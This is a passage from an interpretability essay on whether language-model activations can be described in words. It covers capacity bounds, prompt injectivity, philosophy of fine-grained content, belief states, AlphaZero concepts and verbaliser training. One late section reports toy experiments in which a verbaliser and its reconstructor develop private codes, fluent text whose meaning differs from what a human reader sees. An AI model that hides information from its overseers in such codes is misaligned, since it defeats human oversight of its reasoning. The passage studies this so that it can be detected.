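Kuratov and colleagues required 99 per cent accuracy and gave the model the correct earlier tokens at each step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, point out that the remaining errors fall mostly on the first two tokens. If a model writing on its own gets the first word wrong, it goes on to write a different text. When they required perfect reproduction and lengthened the text one token at a time, a vector for the same model still held 4,400 to 4,800 bits on average.

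The researchers also cut models down to their first few layers. The fewer layers they kept, the less text a vector could hold, so capacity depends on the model reading the vector as well as on the vector itself. The models could do little with these vectors except reproduce the stored text. Placing a vector before a multiple-choice question made models less accurate, even when the prompt also included the original text. When the models had to write out their answers, their performance collapsed almost completely.

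These vectors come from a search for numbers that work, and a model reading ordinary text may never produce anything like them. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), Cho, Yang and colleagues studied ordinary activations from Llama 3.2-1B. They trained an autoencoder to turn each activation into a string of zeros and ones, with a penalty on the information in the strings. The estimated information rose as the model read more tokens, then levelled off, at a higher value in deeper layers. They conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth, and that the model discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. Some of the levelling-off could come from the autoencoder, which may miss small differences between activations.

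These figures don't measure how much of the information matters to the model. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* discusses the reply that tokens may divide the space of vectors into exactly the regions we care about, so the loss is harmless. The post responds that it is hard to believe the best language for a machine would happen to consist of tokens for human speech sounds. Both views are guesses about which differences between activations have consequences, and counting bits can't show which is right.

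### The price of a reconstruction

The capacity of a text is easier to judge against a definite task, such as rebuilding an activation to a certain accuracy. Rate–distortion theory, another of Shannon's inventions, gives the smallest number of bits that can do this. For a number that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², an average squared error of *D* costs at least

*R* = ½ log₂(σ² / *D*)

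The FVE is 1 − *D*/σ², so the same formula becomes

*R* = ½ log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

An FVE of 0.75 therefore needs at least 1 bit per number. According to lecture notes from Stanford, reaching this minimum requires encoding many numbers together. Encoding each number separately with 1 bit leaves 36 per cent of the variance as error, instead of 25 per cent.

Now suppose that an activation consists of 4,096 independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance:

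| FVE | Bits per number | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2,048 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 3,560 |
| 0.9 | 1.66 | 6,800 |
| 0.99 | 3.32 | 13,600 |

Each halving of the remaining error requires another 2,048 bits. The formula also gives the highest possible FVE for a given number of bits, which would be 0.47 for the 1,850 bits in 500 tokens of ordinary English and 0.94 for the full 8,300 bits.

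Natural language autoencoders do better than this with ordinary-looking English, scoring 0.6 to 0.8. Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor scored 0.64 from 12 tokens of the original text, which hold at most about 200 bits. Reaching the same score for independent numbers of equal variance would take about 3,000 bits, so real activations must take far fewer bits to describe.

One likely reason is that some directions vary far more than others. Lecture slides from Linköping University describe the most efficient way to allocate bits in that case, a method engineers call reverse water-filling. One sets a level of error, assigns no bits to any dimension whose variance is below it, and assigns each of the others just enough bits to bring its error down to that level.

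Suppose that 100 dimensions share 90 per cent of the variance and the other 3,996 share the remaining 10 per cent. An FVE of 0.7 allows an error of 30 per cent of the total variance. Ignoring the 3,996 small dimensions uses 10 of these 30 percentage points, which leaves 20 for the 100 large ones, or 0.2 points each. Each large dimension has 0.9 per cent of the variance, so it needs ½ log₂(0.9/0.2), or about 1.1 bits. The total is about 110 bits, compared with 3,560 when all dimensions have equal variance. But an FVE of 0.99 still requires about 7,300 bits, because the small dimensions must then be described too.

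A text that reached 0.7 in this way would leave out 3,996 of the 4,096 dimensions. That could be a serious omission if, as with J-space, the part with little variance has a large effect.

The number of bits needed also depends on the shape of the distribution. Girod notes in the lecture slides *Rate Distortion Theory* that a Gaussian source needs more bits than any other source with the same variance to reach a given accuracy. For example, a number that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has a variance of 1, and one bit reproduces it exactly. For a Gaussian number with the same variance, one bit can achieve an FVE of at most 0.75.

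Information the reconstructor already has can shorten a description the most. Suppose an activation must have come from one of 1,024 known texts, and the reconstructor has stored the activation each text produces. Then 10 bits are enough to rebuild all 4,096 numbers perfectly. A real reconstructor has less information than that, but it starts as a copy of the model under study, so it already has good information about which activations are likely. The size of an activation alone therefore doesn't determine how long its description has to be.

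### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues have an argument that doesn't depend on the length of the text. They count the possible properties of activations, such as "the model is representing Paris", instead of the activations themselves. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A description in words, mathematics or computer code is a finite string of symbols.
2. One could put all such strings into a single endless list, with the shortest first. In mathematical terms, they are countable.
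3. If activations consist of exact real numbers, there are infinitely many possible activations. Any set of them defines a property, which the activations in the set have and all others lack.
4. By a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor, no list can contain every such set, even if the list is endless.
5. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

To prove step 4, we pair each description on the endless list with a different activation. We then define a new property that each of these activations has exactly when its paired description is false of it. The new property disagrees with every description on the list about at least one activation, so none of them describes it.

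The proof is sound, but it applies to every finite notation, so it gives no reason to think that English describes activations worse than mathematics or code does.

Real networks also store each number at limited precision rather than as an exact real number, so they have finitely many states, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. A network with *N* states has 2^*N* properties, and each can be described by a finite list of the states that have it. A network with two numbers that could each be 0 or 1 would have 4 states and 16 properties, which would all fit on one page. With 4,096 numbers at 16 bits, there are up to 2^65,536 states, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The list for a typical property would be far too long for anyone to write.

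For real networks, the problem is the length of the description, and it is severe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^500 strings of 500 tokens, a number with 2,501 digits. That is too few for most states, or most properties, to have a 500-token text of their own.

It is much less clear that this matters, because almost none of these properties mean anything. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this. They call something a representation only if it tracks some regularity across contexts and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation, and they leave which properties qualify to be settled empirically. An arbitrary set of activations would normally fail this test.

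A trained network is a finite file, so anything it computes has a finite description of a kind. The description can point to a place in that file, as in "the states in which neuron 4,012 is above 0.3". Similarly, almost all real numbers have no finite name, but every number that anyone has calculated with has one, including π. The counting argument shows that indescribable properties exist in an idealised network, but not that a real network uses any of them.

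A reader can't learn what a neuron represents from its number and a threshold. Like Šekrst and Geld, Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designation from interpretation, and their counting argument is only about designation.

### The prompt as a description

The prompt that produces an ordinary activation already identifies it exactly in words, since anyone who has the model can run it on the same text and get the same activation, with an FVE of 1. A 20-token prompt takes at most 332 bits, even though the activation takes 65,536 bits to store.

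Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that the activation also determines the prompt. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. They prove that the function from prompts to the final activation at the last token is injective for practically every model of the usual design:

1. Take two different prompts, and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights.
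2. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as *x*² − 2 is zero at only two points on a line.
3. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that keep the two prompts apart. For example, an attention head could copy the first token on which they differ to the last position.
4. The weights that make these two prompts collide therefore have no volume, and weights chosen at random will avoid them with probability 1. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, this holds for all pairs at once.
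5. Training doesn't undo this. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into one without.

Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same row in the embedding matrix.

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision, so a vector can distinguish only a finite number of texts. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can distinguish all texts only up to about 1,931 tokens long, using Llama 3's vocabulary. The smallest Llama 3 model has vectors of this size but accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, according to Scheibner and colleagues. At 16 bits, it has far more possible prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must produce the same activation. Most of these prompts would be gibberish,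 and the chance of coming across such a pair is tiny.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in several models and found none. They compared the activations for 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. Then they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added each token in the vocabulary to them in turn, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the theory to the middle layers and also found no collisions at full precision or when rounding activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number. The hardest pairs to tell apart became harder as prompts got longer.

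This fits with Cho and colleagues' finding that layers have limited bandwidth. Two activations can differ and still be too close for an autoencoder or a later layer to tell apart. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found was only 0.001 apart.

They also recovered prompts from the activations at every position in one layer. Their method tries tokens for the first position until one produces the right activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. Gradients guide the search, so the method doesn't have to try most of the vocabulary. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in about 28 seconds per prompt, while trying tokens at random took more than an hour.

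Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the easier case, where the activations at all positions are available, as a problem with one correct answer that is difficult to compute. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows that the model's full list of next-token probabilities also almost surely identifies the prompt, so in theory the information is lost only when the model picks a single token.

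Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This holds for information about the input, at least in their idealised setting. But the model may have no use for information that exists only as a difference in the third decimal place, in which case it is unimportant that a probe misses it.

A short prompt can identify the activation it produces exactly and still be a very poor interpretation of it. For example, "9 plus 5" identifies the activation it produces in the network that learned clock arithmetic, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the waves that the network uses to find the answer.

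Some vectors may not correspond to any prompt, such as the sums and differences of activations that Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave to their verbalisers.

### Whether every thought has a sentence

An interpretation has to state what an activation represents, but a sentence that does this may not always exist. In the 1970s, the philosopher Jerrold Katz argued for a principle of effability, which holds that every human thought can be expressed by some sentence in every natural language. If people can't find the sentence, Katz would blame their limited vocabulary or memory, not the language. His principle should also cover the contents of activations if they are the kind of thing a person could think.

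Taken strictly, the principle has the same counting problem. For every real number there is a thought that this number is greater than zero, so there are more thoughts than finite sentences. The linguists Terence Langendoen and Paul Postal argued in 1984 that natural languages contain infinitely long sentences. Such sentences would make up the shortage, but nobody could write or read them.

Pointing is a more practical way around this limit. "That stick is longer than this one" expresses a different thought for each pair of sticks, so one sentence can express any number of thoughts. The counting argument doesn't account for this because it gives each string one fixed meaning. A researcher can likewise use "the state that the model is in now" to refer to any state, though this again only refers to the state without describing it.

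Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who study how people understand one another, object that such sentences don't really express the thought. Two people who say "I am tired" use the same words for different thoughts, and the listener has to infer from the situation which thought is meant. On their view, a sentence is usually evidence of a thought, not a complete encoding of it. If they are right, what a description of an activation conveys might also depend on what its reader can infer, much as a reconstruction depends on what the reconstructor knows.

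Katz's principle would give a verbaliser limited help even if it were true. It guarantees that a sentence exists, but the sentence could be far longer than 500 tokens, and the principle provides no method for finding it.

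## Content for which there is no word

Content may be impossible to put into words because the sentence would be too long for anyone to write. It may also be finer than any word, as when someone sees an exact shade of red and can only call it "red". Or nobody may have the concept yet, as nobody in the 17th century had the concept of a gene.

A verbaliser would probably write something vague or false in all three cases, so its failures don't show which gap is responsible, and each gap needs its own evidence.

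Anyone who claims that an internal state is hard to put into words because the description would be too long has to show that no shorter description would do. The strangeness of what the state represents is poor evidence of this. Pierucci and colleagues imagine an internal state that makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". It would be odd for a model to represent this, but one sentence describes it completely.

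To show that a model's internal states carry finer distinctions than words do, one has to find two states that people would describe identically but that the model processes differently.

A missing concept is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to show that a structure is real and affects the model, and also that nobody can say what it represents. The lack of a single word for it isn't enough, since a phrase may describe it. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, but English speakers can also see the difference and describe it in two words.

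### Shades finer than their names

In philosophy, the debate about fine content has mostly been about colour. In 1982 Gareth Evans, who had earlier answered Quine, asked whether we really have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. A person can see the difference between two very similar shades, say red 27 and red 29.
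2. Unless the person is an expert on colour, he or she has no concept of either shade and will judge both samples to be red.
3. The experience therefore represents the colour more specifically than the person's concepts can.

Philosophers call such content nonconceptual, because a state can have it even if its owner lacks the concepts needed to specify it.

John McDowell replied in 1994 that this argument covers only general concepts such as "red 27". Someone looking at a colour sample can also think "that shade", and this concept is as fine-grained as the experience because the sample supplies the detail. According to *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* (Bermúdez and Cahen, 2015), McDowell later changed the phrase to "is coloured thus" after critics objected to the general concept "shade" within it.

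One objection to this reply is that people who have a concept should be able to use it again after the sample is gone. *Nonconceptual Content, Fineness of Grain and Recognitional Capacities* (Abath 2005) describes the reply as depending on a capacity to recognise everything we perceive, but our memory for colours is much less precise than our eyesight. A person may see that two samples differ when they are side by side, but be unable to tell which one they are shown a few seconds later. Defenders of McDowell can deny that a concept has to outlast the sample, as Philippe Chuard did in 2006.

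Another objection is that people have to see a colour before they can point to it, so the pointing can't be what gives the experience its content. Bill Brewer answers that neither comes first, because seeing the colour consists in having a content that includes "that shade". A third objection, from Heck, is that someone under an illusion might seem to see a shade that doesn't exist in nature and that they have never seen before. "That shade" would then refer to nothing, although the experience is of a definite colour.

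*Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience* (Settegast, 2023) defends McDowell's reply, while acknowledging that many philosophers find it inadequate. It argues that perception and thought can have the same content in different forms, sensory in perception and linguistic in thought. Even if this is right, the reply does not prove that perception requires concepts, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people might be able to form a concept for every shade they see without needing that concept to see it.

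The debate has limited relevance to activations, because it is about the concepts of whoever has the experience, whereas a translation depends on the concepts of its reader. One theory of vision describes early processing in terms of zero-crossings, which roughly mark the places where brightness changes sharply. Most people who can see have never heard of zero-crossings, but vision scientists can describe these states precisely. Similarly, an activation could have content that the model has no concept for but that an engineer can easily describe.

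McDowell's phrase "that shade" wouldn't help the engineer, though. It works for two people looking at the same sample, but it conveys nothing over the telephone, whereas a paint code would identify the color. Describing fine-grained content to someone who can't see it requires a scale to measure it on.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Probability is such a scale, and in experiments that use hidden Markov processes, researchers know exactly which probabilities a model should represent. A hidden Markov process is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it outputs a token and moves to a new state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees only the tokens.

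*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that outputs 0, then 1, then 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. Call its three states Zero, One and Random. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle started gives each state a probability of ⅓. Suppose the first digit is 1. The process was either in One (probability ⅓) or in Random and happened to output a 1 (probability ⅓ × ½ = ⅙). The first is twice as likely, so the observer now thinks there is a ⅔ chance that the process has moved from One to Random and a ⅓ chance that it has moved from Random to Zero.

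In general, if η is the row of probabilities before token *x* arrives, the new row is

η′ = η*T*(*x*) / sum of the entries of η*T*(*x*)

where *T*(*x*) is a grid of numbers. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* outputs *x* and moves to state *j*. Shai and colleagues call η the belief state. For the example, the rule gives:

| Digits seen | Zero | One | Random | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
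|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The last two beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. After 0, 1, that later digit is certain to be 0. After 1, 0, it has a one in four chance of being 0. A model that kept only its prediction for the next digit would predict later digits less accurately.

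A belief about which of three states a process is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3's tokens without showing it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from its final 64-number activations to points in the triangle, and the mapped activations formed nearly the same fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals by itself.

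The Mess3 fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the belief and the next-token prediction are linearly equivalent in this process, so no linear probe could tell which one the model represents. Shai and colleagues also studied a process with 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

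No single layer represented these 36 beliefs well. Recovering them required combining the activations from all layers, so a verbaliser that reads one layer would probably have missed much of the structure. Even for Mess3, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the predicted fractal appears in the final layer's output, but a different one appears partway through the network.

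In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues prompted six open language models with strings of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, 30 of them designed for the study. The models had not been trained specifically on such processes, but linear probes recovered the belief states from their activations with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. The researchers also edited the part of the activation that the probes had identified. Targeted edits left the models' predictions about as good as before, while substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. The models therefore seem to use the belief state, at least for these artificial strings.

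Everyday English describes such beliefs coarsely. "It's probably in the first state" covers a large part of the triangle. Whole percentages distinguish 5,151 beliefs about three states, and one more decimal place distinguishes 501,501. With enough decimal places, English can describe a belief to any desired precision. The update rule fits on one line and gives the exact belief after every possible string. This content is too fine for everyday words, but anyone who learns the mathematics can express it.

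Other continuous beliefs have a similar form. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that the beliefs models form about the mean and spread of a distribution lie on smooth curved surfaces. Such a belief could be written as two numbers, the mean and the spread.

This exactness depends on knowing the process, and nobody can list all the hidden states behind ordinary text. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief about those states would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so models would have to compress it. A belief about a million possibilities takes about a million numbers to write down, so the difficulty becomes the length of the description rather than its precision. Whether models have similar structures for things like a word's syntactic role is still an open question, according to *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

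In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) came closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents while steering it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions. The directions were arranged on an imaginary ring, and each stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before one of its two neighbours replaced it.

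A small model trained on these documents learned to track the active direction. A linear probe on its activations identified the correct direction out of eight 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer that knew the whole set-up. The model had also arranged the eight states in a ring, and the true order fitted its activations better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

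No language has a word for this variable, but a few English sentences are enough to explain it. Jerpelea deliberately chose directions whose meaning was hard to spot, and someone who found the ring without knowing where the text came from might well think it represented something beyond human concepts.

### Chess concepts taught by example

Chess offers a better test for missing concepts, because a machine can learn it without learning from people. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people don't have.

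To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the chosen line of play with those along rejected lines. They looked for a vector *v* for which

*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at every step, where *z* is the activation. Among the vectors that met this condition, they preferred those with few non-zero numbers. Such a vector might stand for whatever the chosen plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

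Many of these vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained this version on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

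To test for novelty, the researchers passed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted a set of basis vectors from each. They kept a concept only if the vectors from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of vectors from human games. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. It measures what appears in human games, not everything people can think of, since a grandmaster may know an idea but never dare to play it.

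Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or explanations. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
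| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, so the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who already look for non-obvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept.

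Some of the best players in the world at first missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves, and a small number of examples seems to have helped them. But the study doesn't show whether AlphaZero has other concepts that humans can't learn. Its selection method kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, so it would probably have discarded any that were impossible to teach.

It is also unclear whether the players learned anything they could put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward, provokes a pawn move, and then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the black king, which later makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. This explanation uses only ordinary chess terms. But a second puzzle for the same concept involves a quite different plan, and Schut and colleagues admit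 that what the two have in common isn't immediately clear. They add that any description in words will resemble existing ideas. A player might therefore learn to use a concept that nobody can define, as a listener can learn to recognise a composer's style.

### Structures that resist interpretation

Pierucci and colleagues consider the stronger possibility that a model uses a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. They call this a xeno-representation. An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas, such as a mermaid, doesn't qualify.

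Researchers could designate a xeno-representation even though they couldn't interpret it, and Pierucci and colleagues turn this into a research method. Interpretability work often begins with a human concept, such as refusal, and looks for a matching direction. They propose working in the opposite order:

1. Find an internal structure that recurs across prompts and datasets, without asking what it means.
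2. Change it and observe the effects, using random changes of the same size as a comparison. Confirm the effects on new data, since a search through many structures will turn up some striking results by chance.
3. Map its geometry, including which other states lie near it and which transformations leave it unchanged.
4. Only then look for a description in human terms.

Researchers should be able to locate a xeno-representation reliably, changing it should affect the model, and attempts to interpret it should give weak or inconsistent answers even though the structure itself stays the same. The evidence for one is stronger if independent methods find related structures.

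One imagined example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "Overturned expectation" roughly fits all three, but the model might be tracking something more exact. Another is a group of states that a model treats as interchangeable, although nobody can find what they have in common.

The third sign is the least reliable, because the interpreters may be at fault. The texts that activate the "John" neuron seem unrelated, so it could have passed as a candidate for content with no word until Shone and Dunlap looked at what it contributes. People could have made the same mistake with Jerpelea's ring. A structure may also be hard to interpret because it mixes several familiar things, or because the tool that found it divided the activation badly.

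Uninterpreted structures could still be useful. If some state reliably came before harmful actions, a monitor could watch for it even if no one knew what it represented. But without an interpretation, it would be hard to predict which new situations the warning would still work in.

### Whether researchers find only what they look for

Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in language models, such as sentiment, truth and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. They suggest the methods select for familiar concepts. Probes start from a concept someone already has, and researchers usually judge even sparse autoencoders by whether people can name their features.

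This criticism of the methods seems largely right, but it only explains how researchers could have missed strange representations. It isn't evidence that they exist. Methods that start from the model also let researchers count what they can't label, which was only a few per cent of the neurons in Cammarata's audits. That counts against the view that most individual neurons represent something alien, but it doesn't rule out strange concepts. One could be spread over many neurons that each look ordinary, and raters may be too generous with their labels.

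Language models learn from text that people wrote, and then from human instructions and preferences, so the distinctions people make should often be useful to them. Pierucci and colleagues agree and expect a large overlap between models' concepts and human ones, but point out that not every useful intermediate step has to match a human concept. An unexpected step may also turn out to be familiar. The network that learned clock arithmetic, for example, used mathematics that people had known for about two centuries.

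AlphaZero provides stronger evidence because it was trained without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from its activations. Chess itself apparently makes some concepts useful to any strong player.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". The lower accuracy shows that human concepts were harder to detect there, but not that concepts unknown to people had replaced them.

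Another argument starts from the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that increasingly capable models come to represent the world in the same way, even if they learn from different kinds of data. If so, people might share some of these representations, since they learn about the same world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the comparisons for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, although the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models. Similarity between models would in any case be only indirect evidence about people, because two electronic noses could both detect a difference between smells that no person notices.

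Nobody has yet confirmed that a xeno-representation exists. Pierucci and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, the grandmasters seem to have learned some of the new chess concepts, and belief states have an exact mathematical description.

It is also unclear what would confirm that no word could express a structure's content. An interpretation that fails today might succeed later, with better tools or a new word, so the evidence could show only that a concept is missing for now. The more researchers learn about when a structure is active and what it does, the closer they come to having a concept of it. Biologists worked with genes this way for decades, knowing them by their effects on offspring before anyone knew what they were made of.

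## What is lost in a poorer language, and how a language can be extended

A verbaliser has to write something even when its language has no word that fits. Suppose a model's activation represents the hour on a clock face as one of twelve equally likely points on a ring. Identifying the point takes log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. The verbaliser's language has only four words: "top" covers 11, 12 and 1 o'clock, "right" covers 2 to 4, "bottom" covers 5 to 7, and "left" covers 8 to 10. One word conveys log₂ 4, or 2, of the 3.58 bits. The other 1.58 bits would specify which of the three hours covered by the word is the right one.

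### Four ways to translate the ring

The verbaliser can merge neighbouring hours and write "top" for 11, 12 and 1 o'clock, which is true but inexact. Training for reconstruction favours this when there is room for only one word. If the ring has a radius of 1, the reconstructor's best output after "top" is the average of the three points, which gives an average squared error of 0.17. Always outputting the centre gives an error of 1, so the FVE is 0.83, although the word carries only 2 bits, or 56 per cent of the information needed to identify the hour. The FVE is this high only if the merged hours are neighbours. Words for sets such as 12, 4 and 8 o'clock would also carry 2 bits, but those three points average to the centre, so the FVE would be 0.

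A penalty for false statements also favours merging. Suppose the verbaliser can tell only which quarter of the ring the state is in. It gains a point for naming the right hour, loses a point for naming a wrong one, and scores nothing for "top". A guess at the hour is right one time in three, so it loses a third of a point on average, and "top" is the better answer. This is probably why descriptions became vague when Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training.

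With more room, the verbaliser can use a longer phrase, such as "top, left" for 11 o'clock, "top, top" for 12 and "top, right" for 1. Two words have 16 combinations, enough for twelve hours. Reconstruction training rewards this as long as the extra word doesn't displace something more useful. The verbaliser that quoted about 11 consecutive tokens of the source is an extreme case. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to single concepts. It completes a first token into candidate phrases, turns each phrase into a direction and compares that direction with the activation.

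The verbaliser can also add detail that it hasn't read from the activations. If it can read only the quarter, it might still write "top, left". A test that gives a point for the right hour and no penalty for a wrong one rewards guessing. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that the LatentQA training questions also encourage guessing, because the activations often don't readily reveal the answers.

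Reconstruction training neither rewards nor penalises such guesses. The reconstructor learns to ignore the second word because it is random, so the FVE stays at 0.83. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for this in the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time and rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, since a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

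Finally, training the verbaliser and its reconstructor together can lead them to use words with a private meaning. The verbaliser might write "top, right" at 11 o'clock and "top, left" at 1, and make the same swap in the other three quarters. As in the relabelling proof, the reconstructor reverses the swap, so the FVE is 1 even though the text is false for eight of the twelve hours.

Dingeto found private codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial texts, where the true content of every activation was known. Changing the words that carried a code damaged the reconstruction 53 to 89 per cent of the time. With an independent reconstructor, this fell to 8 to 23 per cent, while changing true claims still affected the reconstruction. In one case, the code occupied the place of a fact that the model had not read yet, so those words could not have been describing the activation.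 These were toy systems, and paraphrasing tests on the much larger Claude autoencoders found little sign of private codes.

The table compares the four options. The last column applies to a reader who takes the words literally and pictures the hour they name, or the average if they name several hours.

| Option | Text at 11 o'clock | FVE for the verbaliser's own reconstructor | FVE for a literal reader |
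|---|---|---|---|
| Merge neighbours | "top" | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Use a longer phrase | "top, left" | 1 | 1 |
| Guess the detail | "top" and one of three second words at random | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Use words privately | "top, right" | 1 | 0.33 |

### What the reader cannot see

Researchers can expose a guess by sampling many descriptions of the same activation, because a guessed word will vary between samples. They can expose a private code by using an independent reconstructor, which will decode it incorrectly. Neither check detects merging, because "top" is true, stays the same in every sample and means the same to everyone.

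Ordinary translation has the same problem. French speakers choose between "tu" and "vous", usually according to how well they know the person they are talking to. English uses "you" for both, and nothing in the translation shows that the French was more specific. Similarly, someone who reads "top" can't tell whether the activation contained an exact hour or only a quarter of the ring. The fluency and accuracy of a description are therefore not evidence that it is complete.

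Researchers have to go back to the activations to find what a description has merged. They could collect the activations that receive the same description and check whether the model treats them differently. On the ring, they would find three separate points described as "top". The noise-based autoencoder built by Lek and colleagues might help, because its reconstructor learns the whole range of activations that fit a text and not just their average. Lek and colleagues use this range to train the verbaliser, but it could also show how much a description leaves open, though it would not put the missing part into words.

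### Whether a verbaliser can mark its gaps

A more helpful verbaliser might write "top, and something more exact that I can't express", but none of the usual training objectives encourages this. The warning would have to appear only when something was missing. If the verbaliser added it to every description, the warning would give the reconstructor no information, and training would probably remove it, as it removed the sentence about Carthage.

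Research so far has mostly asked a simpler question, which is whether a verbaliser can tell when its answer is likely to be wrong. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four activation oracles on models that had each learned to hide one of 20 secret words. They compared five measures of confidence, with 6,000 samples for each measure and oracle. The scores below give the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

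| Measure of confidence | Score across the four oracles |
|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability of "very high" among five fixed labels | 0.64–0.81 |
| The probability of the answer word | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 |
| The relative probability of each of the 20 possible words | 0.92–0.96 |

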